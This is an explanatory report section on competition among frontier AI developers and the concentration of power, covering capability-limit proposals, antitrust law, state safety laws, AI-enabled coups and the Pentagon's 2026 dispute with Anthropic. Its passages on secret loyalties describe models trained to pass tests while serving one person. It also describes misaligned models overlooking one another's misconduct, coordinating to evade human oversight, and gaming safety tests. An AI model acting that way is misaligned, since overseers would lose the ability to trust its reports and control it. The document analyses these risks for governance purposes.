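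A newer test involves embedded evaluators, who are outside experts with access similar to employees'. Anthropic committed to them on its own in September 2026 and has since begun working with some. The White House has recommended similar steps for the whole industry, so if other labs follow, it will again be hard to tell whether they are imitating Anthropic or responding to government pressure.

Independent comparisons suggest that the leading labs' practices have become more alike. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* gave Anthropic a C+, OpenAI a C and Google DeepMind a C−. In December, Anthropic's grade was unchanged, while OpenAI rose to a C+ and Google DeepMind to a C. In both editions, every other company got a D or lower, and no company got more than a D for its plans to control AI that surpasses people. If Anthropic's example had raised standards across the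 industry, the other companies' grades would probably have improved more.

In early 2026, the *International AI Safety Report* counted 12 companies that had published or updated safety frameworks during the previous year. The count does not measure how strict those frameworks are. Cotra points out that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control, and that training may teach models only to do well on the tests. Comparisons of the frameworks therefore measure mainly what companies promise and publish.

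### What buyers reward

Businesses have more reason than consumers to pay for reliability. An agent that misreads its instructions could delete a company's records or send a client's data to the wrong person. But a buyer mainly cares about failures that would affect its own business. A bank may choose the agent that makes the fewest errors without asking whether the agent's developer can control the next model.

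Anthropic leads in enterprise spending, perhaps because businesses reward reliability, but they could equally be paying for its models' programming skill. Sales after the Hugging Face incident suggest that new capabilities can matter more to some buyers than a safety failure. The results of OpenAI's investigation became public in late August, and GPT-6 Astra came out on 3 September. Marshall reported that OpenAI overtook Anthropic in spending on OpenRouter in the week of 7 September.

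But OpenRouter's customers can switch models more easily than most buyers, and they had no alternative with a clean record. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) acknowledges that similar but less severe incidents had happened at other companies, including Amodei's own.

Consumers sometimes want the opposite of what a safety team would choose. OpenAI withdrew a sycophantic update to GPT-4o in April 2025. When it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 that August, so many users missed the older model's warmer manner that the company brought GPT-4o back for subscribers within days. A company that sells companionship would face this pressure all the time. One that sells agents to banks would face less of it, because a bank has little use for an agent that agrees with everything its staff say.

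### Proposals for joint limits

Leaders of several rival labs said in September that AI development should slow down. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) describes obstacles to slowing down, including competition at home and abroad, the profit motive and opposition from President Trump. Anthropic and OpenAI were also preparing to sell shares to the public, though OpenAI said it would wait until after 2026 while it worked on safety.

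On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would rise as safety methods improved, and a lab would have to show that its safeguards were good enough before passing each one. Altman and Brockman want labs to keep competing within these limits, and they praise competition for giving people choice and helping to prevent a concentration of power.

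They suggest measuring capability by perplexity, which is another way of expressing pre-training loss:

perplexity = e^loss

The loss of 0.7 in the earlier example corresponds to a perplexity of about 2. A better model has a lower perplexity, so a limit would be the lowest perplexity a lab could reach.

Kaplan welcomed the idea of shared measures but raised three objections to this one. First, it misses what models learn after pre-training. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) gives his example of GPT-4.5, which had a lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower on capability. A limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. Second, a lab could change its training to make the loss look worse without making the model less capable.

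His third objection is that labs would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement-learning exercises contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan would also track a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. Labs would find it harder to game all of these measures than loss alone, but they would have to agree on how to measure each one.

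Whether a limit applies to speed or capability would affect which labs benefit. Suppose a leader has a capability of 100, a follower has 90, and each can improve by 5 points a month. If both have to slow to 2 points a month, the leader stays 10 points ahead. If they instead agree to a ceiling of 110, the leader reaches it after two months and the follower after four, and the lead disappears. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, makes a common criticism of Amodei, that Anthropic is winning the race he wants to slow. A speed limit could protect Anthropic's position, but a ceiling like the one OpenAI proposes would let others catch up.

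Altman and Brockman's proposal doesn't specify the first limit, who would check it or what would happen to a lab that broke it. OpenAI had faced the same problem in 2023, when Altman, Brockman and Sutskever called for strong public oversight of the most powerful systems in *Governance of superintelligence* and admitted, "We don't yet know how to design such a mechanism". Labs now also have to overcome public distrust, which Olson calls the critical barrier in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* (2026).

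Labs outside the pause agreement could keep developing their models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Breitbart that the United States couldn't pause "because the Chinese won't pause". Moonshot is only two or three months behind the best public models, so an American pause of half a year could let it take the lead.

A lab could reduce that risk by stopping on its own terms and resuming if nobody followed, as Irving (2026) proposes in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*. Its capability researchers would move to safety and product work during the pause. The plan resembles the conditional promises in Fudenberg and Koh's game, except that the lab would have to stop first. Irving admits that the lab would have to decide from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals were really following, and that companies seldom act on such evidence.

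### Competition law

An agreement between AI developers to slow down could be illegal. The Sherman Act, the main US competition law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and competitors that jointly hold back better products can hurt customers as much as competitors that fix prices. In September, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google over an alleged agreement to slow AI development, claiming that the slowdown could harm paying subscribers (AP, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026).

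The complaint relies on the companies' public statements, according to Stan (2026) in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*. Amodei had written that coordinating the pace of development would need an exemption from competition law, and Altman had said that OpenAI wouldn't wait for one. These statements don't prove that the companies made an agreement. If each company decided separately to slow down after the same incidents, there would be no agreement to punish.

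Good intentions may not protect AI developers from antitrust law if they agree to limit capability. In 1978, the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding because it said low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court held that competitors can't justify an agreement by arguing that competition itself is dangerous. The argument for a joint limit on AI capability is close to the one the Court rejected.

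AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", which implies that the labs want to protect their market from newcomers (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson questioned the companies' sincerity in asking for safety rules and an exemption at the same time (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

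A small group of companies with legal permission to limit progress could also use their meetings to weaken competition, so it is reasonable to be suspicious of an antitrust exemption. But the labs can do a lot of joint safety work without one. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for this work than the debate suggests. For example, companies can describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask whether it would object.

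Shared testing is easier to defend than a shared limit on how fast labs improve their models, because each lab still sets its own pace. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed an industry body that would test models before release. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed the idea, based on the body that oversees American stockbrokers. Such a body could still shut out smaller labs if its tests were very expensive or if the large labs wrote the rules to suit themselves.

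### Laws that apply to all large developers

A government can set the same rule for every large developer without needing them to agree with one another. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require such reports within 72 hours (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026).

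These laws remove part of the advantage of being careless, since a lab can't save money by hiding incidents while its rivals report them. But each lab still chooses most of its own safeguards, and none of the laws limits how quickly it can improve its models. Amodei wants legislation to also require embedded evaluators and a limit on how quickly AI can improve itself.

The penalties are also small. New York's fine for a first violation is at most $1 million, which Anthropic earned in about eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. The risk of bad publicity or losing customers probably matters more to a company of that size.

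New York's duties apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. This threshold makes entry easier by sparing small labs the cost of compliance, but it also exempts a small specialised lab that adapts a powerful open-weight model for a dangerous use.

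## Arguments about power under one developer and under several

Laws like New York's work only if governments can enforce them against companies whose products they may also need. A developer that won most of the market would have more money than today's labs and fewer rivals that could replace it, so it might gain influence over its own regulators. Korinek and Vipra warn that AI reaching general human ability in a concentrated market could lead to an unprecedented accumulation of power. Amodei, who would be one of the beneficiaries, has said he is "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with the power AI companies have already gained (Angelo, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort*).

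### From market share to political power

Spending money is the most familiar way for businesses to influence politics. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei writes that Anthropic intends to give "substantial financial backing" to its proposals on testing AI models and on job losses. The testing rules would also apply to Anthropic, but a company can just as easily fund rules that favour it.

A dominant developer also has more reason to lobby than any one of several rivals. Suppose a weaker law would save the industry $1 billion. A developer with the whole market would spend up to $1 billion to get it. Each of four equal developers would save only $250 million and would prefer the others to pay for the campaign. They might also want different laws, so that some of their lobbying would offset the rest.

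Developers can also influence what people read, since many users get news and advice from an AI assistant. If 60 percent of voters used the same assistant, and it persuaded one in 100 of them to switch from one candidate to the other, the gap between the candidates would change by 1.2 percentage points, enough to decide a close election. If four developers shared those users equally, any one of them could change the gap by only 0.3 points. But if all four assistants favoured the same candidate because their developers had trained them on similar text, the combined change could still be 1.2 points.

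Control over access is another source of power. Before Anthropic let outsiders use Claude Mythos Preview, it briefed senior officials at several government agencies and then chose which partners would get the model first. If several labs have similar models, a bank that one lab turns away can go to another. If only one lab has such a model, its choice of customers could determine which companies or countries can defend themselves against the newest cyberattacks.

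Governments can also become dependent on an AI developer. In March 2026, the Pentagon allowed up to 180 days to remove Claude from its systems, even though it regarded Claude as a security risk and had other suppliers. An agency with only one possible supplier would find it much harder to punish that supplier or refuse its terms.

### AI-enabled coups

In the extreme case, a small group could use AI to take over a country. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) analyses this danger for AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategy and cyberattacks. According to the summary in Forethought's *AI-enabled coups*, the most likely plotters are leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials, and a takeover could happen even in an established democracy.

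A coup normally needs the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, any of whom might refuse or warn others. AI systems that obeyed only one leader could replace those soldiers and officials. Amodei has the same worry about automated drones, because trained soldiers are more likely to object to an unlawful order. Having several developers gives little protection against this, because a head of state could buy drones from five companies and have all five program them to obey no one else.

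Competition helps more against what Davidson and colleagues call secret loyalties. A developer could train a model to behave normally in tests but serve one person when a rare situation arose. If an army bought its AI from several developers, a plotter at one company would control only part of the army's AI. Rivals might also discover the loyalty. If four expert teams each had an independent 20 percent chance of finding it, there would be a 59 percent chance that at least one team succeeded. However, rivals usually see only a model's answers, not its parameters, and teams that used the same tests might all miss it.

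Having many specialised labs may add less protection than it seems to. If a hundred labs build on two general models, a loyalty hidden in one of them could reach dozens of products. The labs might not notice it, since they would mostly test for skill in fields such as law or medicine.

The third danger is that a few people have exclusive access to AI capable of helping with a coup. More developers at the frontier would make such access less exclusive. But Davidson and colleagues also consider how concentrated access is within a project. A market with five equal developers could still be dangerous if only the chief executive and a few staff at one of them could use its best unreleased model without supervision.

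### One Western project or several

Some people want to merge the leading Western labs into a single AGI project. Forethought finds it "very unclear" whether this would be better than having several projects, but tentatively thinks a merger would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power.

A merged project would have no Western competitor, so the rest of the world would probably get worse access to advanced AI. Competing companies have to sell good products early and cheaply, while a single project could keep its best systems for itself. The project would probably also have closer ties to the US government, because a president has limited time and can be much more involved in one project than in five.

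The benefits are less certain. A merger would reduce racing between Western labs, but regulation might achieve much of the same reduction while leaving them separate. Forethought is also unsure how a merger would affect the race between the United States and China. If pooling American computing power lengthened the US lead, the country could slow down later without falling behind. For example, if the most dangerous stage required a nine-month pause, a 12-month lead would be long enough, but a six-month lead wouldn't.

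China could respond by pooling its own computing power. The American lead might then stay at six months, and both countries would reach the dangerous stage sooner. A merged project could also lose time to bureaucracy or a lack of new ideas, and China might try to slow it down, for instance by blockading Taiwan. American leaders who had justified the merger as a way to beat China would find it politically difficult to stop.

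Forethought's verdict depends partly on how high people think the risk of an AI takeover is. Suppose a merger would cut that risk by a quarter but add 4 percentage points to the risk of a permanent dictatorship. If the takeover risk starts at 8 percent, the merger removes only 2 points and makes things worse overall, but at 40 percent it removes 10 points and makes things better. Forethought puts the risk from misaligned AI below 10 percent and acknowledges that many others put it higher.

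Supporters of a merger sometimes argue that high training costs will leave only one project anyway. Forethought replies that a second project has reason to enter if revenue is more than double the training cost. That rule overstates when a second project would enter, because competition lowers prices. In the earlier Cournot example with a training cost of 10, a monopolist earned more than double that cost, but the market couldn't support a second firm.

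### Theft and accidents

Security is one of the strongest arguments for a merger, since a thief who wants a powerful model can target the least secure lab. Suppose a spy agency tries to steal a model from each of four labs. Three of the labs each have a 5 percent chance of losing theirs, and the fourth has a 30 percent chance. If these chances are independent, the agency has a 40 percent chance of getting at least one model. Perfect security at the first three labs would lower this only to 30 percent, while raising the fourth lab to their current standard would lower it to 19 percent.

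A merged project would have fewer systems to defend and could get help from government security experts. It would also be a more attractive target, so attacks on it might be more serious and come earlier. If it had a 20 percent chance of losing its model, it would be safer than the four labs in the example, but no safer than four labs that all met the higher standard. Forethought sees no reason in principle why the US government couldn't help several labs reach that standard, but admits its authors aren't security experts.

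The value of a stolen model also depends on what a thief could download for free. The best open-weight models are months behind public proprietary ones, so stealing a model already on sale would save the thief only a few months. An unreleased model that could speed up AI research would be a much greater loss.

More projects may also mean more chances for someone to build a dangerous system. If each of four labs independently has a 5 percent chance of losing control of its AI, the chance that at least one does is again about 19 percent. That chance would be smaller if the labs used similar methods, because they would tend to fail together. A merged project might also train as many experimental models as the four labs did. The risk depends on how many companies train dangerous models, how many they train, and how carefully they test them.

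### A national project and a dominant company

A company that won the market would differ from a government-backed project because its former rivals might still have chips, staff and older models. Some could come back if it raised prices or became careless, whereas a government-backed merger would move all those people and chips into one organisation. A dominant company would also have to keep selling its products to satisfy investors, unless it expected to gain more by keeping its best models for its own research.

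The government could also check a private company through courts, regulators and competition law, but it would have less reason to check a project it ran itself. On the other hand, voters can remove a government but not a chief executive.

China would probably see a national AGI project as a greater threat than a company with a high market share. A dominant company would therefore be less likely to provoke a Chinese national project, at least until the US government took control of it or came to depend on it for military work.

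A private AI developer might come under government control in practice. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth warned Anthropic that he might use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private production for national defence. He could have used it to force Anthropic to supply Claude without its usual restrictions. If the market narrowed to one developer, that developer could become a government-backed project in the same way, even if nobody had planned a merger.

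### Whether several developers would check one another

The case for several developers assumes that each can limit the others. Amodei told Patel that he doubted this would work with three or four companies whose models all derive from the same thing, or perhaps with any number of companies. His main worry is that attacking may become much easier than defending. One person with a very capable model might then cause damage that all the other models together couldn't prevent.

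Equally good models may not give attackers and defenders equal power, because defence can take longer than attack. For example, an attacker's model might find a flaw in hospital software today that the attacker can exploit tomorrow. A rival lab's model might find the same flaw today, but hospitals would need a month to install the repair.

Defenders can do better if they get a new model first. That was the idea behind Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic used Mythos for defensive cybersecurity work. But this approach depends on the leading lab choosing to give defenders a head start, and it works less well if several labs reach the same capability at about the same time and one of them releases its model immediately.

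Similar models may also be poor at catching one another's mistakes, because they often make the same ones. A lab that uses a competitor's model to check its own may therefore get less protection than it expects. A misaligned model might even deliberately overlook misconduct by another. AI agents selling competing products have kept prices high without exchanging messages, and models trying to avoid human oversight might similarly coordinate without an explicit agreement. That is speculation from a much simpler experiment, but it is a reason not to assume that models from different labs will oppose one another.

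The companies could cooperate against the public. Four developers can agree on what to ask of Congress more easily than forty, and all four would gain from weak liability laws. Some also have financial ties, since Amazon and Google both own parts of Anthropic while developing competing models.

Patel objected that a balance of power among humans would face the same difficulty if attack became easier than defence. Amodei didn't claim to have a solution. He thinks the world will eventually need some form of government that can control very large numbers of AI systems while preserving freedom, probably with AI that monitors for threats such as bioterrorism. In the meantime, he wants developers to adopt safeguards while there are still only a few of them.

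His objection is strongest for sudden attacks. Rivals can still limit a developer's slower abuses of power, even if their models could not defeat its model in a conflict. If the developer raises its prices or makes its assistant favour one political party, customers have time to notice and switch, and rivals can publish evidence against it.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic partly tested how rival suppliers affect the power of a government and of a developer. The Pentagon had been using Claude under terms that forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. It asked Anthropic to permit all lawful uses instead.

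On 24 February, Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had "many other vendors to choose from", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). He gave Anthropic three days to accept. When it refused, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth then announced that the Pentagon would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk and military contractors could no longer do business with it.

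Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to supply the Pentagon's classified systems (Kahn, 2026). xAI had also agreed to provide Grok, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s*. These alternatives made it easier for the Pentagon to reject Anthropic's terms.

The quality of the alternatives matters as well as their number. Suppose Claude is worth 100 to the Pentagon without restrictions and 90 with them. The Pentagon does better by accepting the restrictions if the best rival model is worth 70, but by switching if the rival is worth 95. A developer can therefore insist on limits more easily when it has a clear lead.

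Events after the ban fit this reasoning. On 3 March, Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a risk. The next day, a senior Pentagon official wrote to Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. In April, after Anthropic announced Mythos, White House officials discussed working with the company, and news reports said that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun using the model. A court had blocked the government-wide ban by then, but the agencies did not have to adopt Mythos.

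Anthropic could afford to lose the Pentagon as a customer. Their agreement was worth at most $200 million over two years, or $25 million a quarter, which is less than 0.2 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic was much smaller in February, but it already had many private customers. A lab that specialised in military AI would have found it far harder to refuse the Pentagon.

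The ban on contractors was a much greater threat. Anthropic told the US District Court for the Northern District of California that the full restrictions could cost it billions of dollars in 2026. More than 100 business customers contacted the company with concerns, and one partner switched to a competing model for its work with the US Food and Drug Administration. Being able to switch easily protects customers from a powerful developer, but it also helped the government frighten Anthropic's customers away.

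### What the rivals agreed to

It is less clear whether competition weakened the limits on military AI. OpenAI says in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) that its contract permits "all lawful purposes" but rules out mass domestic surveillance and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons, and limits high-stakes automated decisions. Within days of the announcement, OpenAI and the Pentagon added a specific ban on intentional surveillance of Americans, including with data bought from companies.

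OpenAI's wording on weapons is weaker than Anthropic's. It forbids the AI from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. But OpenAI provides its models only through the cloud, and says they therefore can't power fully autonomous weapons. It also keeps control of its safety software and involves its own security-cleared staff. Anthropic had relied on a contract it couldn't enforce technically, and couldn't see how the Pentagon used Claude. Amodei reportedly told his staff that OpenAI's safeguards were "safety theater".

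OpenAI replaced Anthropic as a supplier, but it also opposed the designation and asked the Pentagon to offer every lab the same terms. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. If every lab had insisted on the same limits, Hegseth would have had no other supplier to switch to. But the limits would then have depended on an agreement between competitors, any of which could have won the contract by breaking it.

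### The court cases

Anthropic sued under two laws and got opposite results. In August, the California court set aside the designation Hegseth had made under a defence procurement law. The judge found that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it. She noted that the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model.

In September, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under a separate 2018 law. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains that Anthropic can't switch off a model the Pentagon is already running, but the Pentagon will need new versions, and Anthropic shapes the behaviour of each one through training. The majority held that this created a risk under that law even if Anthropic's intentions were good.

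That reasoning could apply to any developer, since they all train new versions of their models. In her dissent, Judge Karen Henderson warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same designation. Competition lets the government choose among suppliers, but it doesn't protect them if the government can threaten each one in turn.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the September ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The petition was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably take the case. The Pentagon's designation remains in force until a court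 overturns that ruling.

The Pentagon would have found it harder to exclude a single dominant developer, because it would have had no substitute. But it would also have had more reason to compel that developer, as Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act suggests. The developer might have gained a veto over military policy, or the government might have gained control of the developer.

### Safeguards for each outcome

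The best safeguards depend on which organisation is likely to have too much power.

| Outcome | Main danger | Possible safeguard | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One dominant company | It keeps its best models for itself or its allies | Outside oversight and compulsory access for others | The government may depend on it too much to punish it |
| One government-backed project | The same leaders control the state and the strongest AI | The project only pre-trains and tests models, and private companies adapt and sell them | The leaders can change the rules |
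| Several general developers | They race, and thieves target the least secure | Common security standards, and official approval before a large increase in capability | The government may write poor rules or enforce them unfairly |
| Many specialised labs using a few general models | They all inherit the same hidden fault | Independent inspection of the general models | Small labs have little power to demand it |

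Forethought suggests requiring a leading developer to sell rivals the parameters of any model trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best one. Effective computing power includes gains from better training methods as well as from more chips. If spending and efficiency keep changing at the rates Epoch AI estimates, effective computing power will quadruple every eight months, so a tenfold gap would equal about 13 months of progress. Open-weight models already trail the best public models by less than that, so the rule would help only if one developer got much further ahead than any is today.

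A single project could also sell access to its models widely, but Forethought points out that its leaders could reverse that policy. A company with strong rivals has to keep selling good products to survive. Forethought has seen no plan that would clearly stop a single project from ignoring its own checks once it had enough power.

Inspecting models for secret loyalties would be useful however many developers there are, if inspectors could examine a model's parameters and training as well as its answers. Amodei wants autonomous weapons to respond to court orders, legislation and senior human officers, so that no leader could command them alone.

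Amodei also wants outside experts to test the most powerful models and the government to have the authority to block dangerous ones. The Pentagon dispute makes it easy to see how an administration might use that authority to punish a company it disliked. His proposal would require protection against political favouritism and limit the authority to four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. Private firms could do the testing instead of a government agency, but the government would still decide which firms could test.
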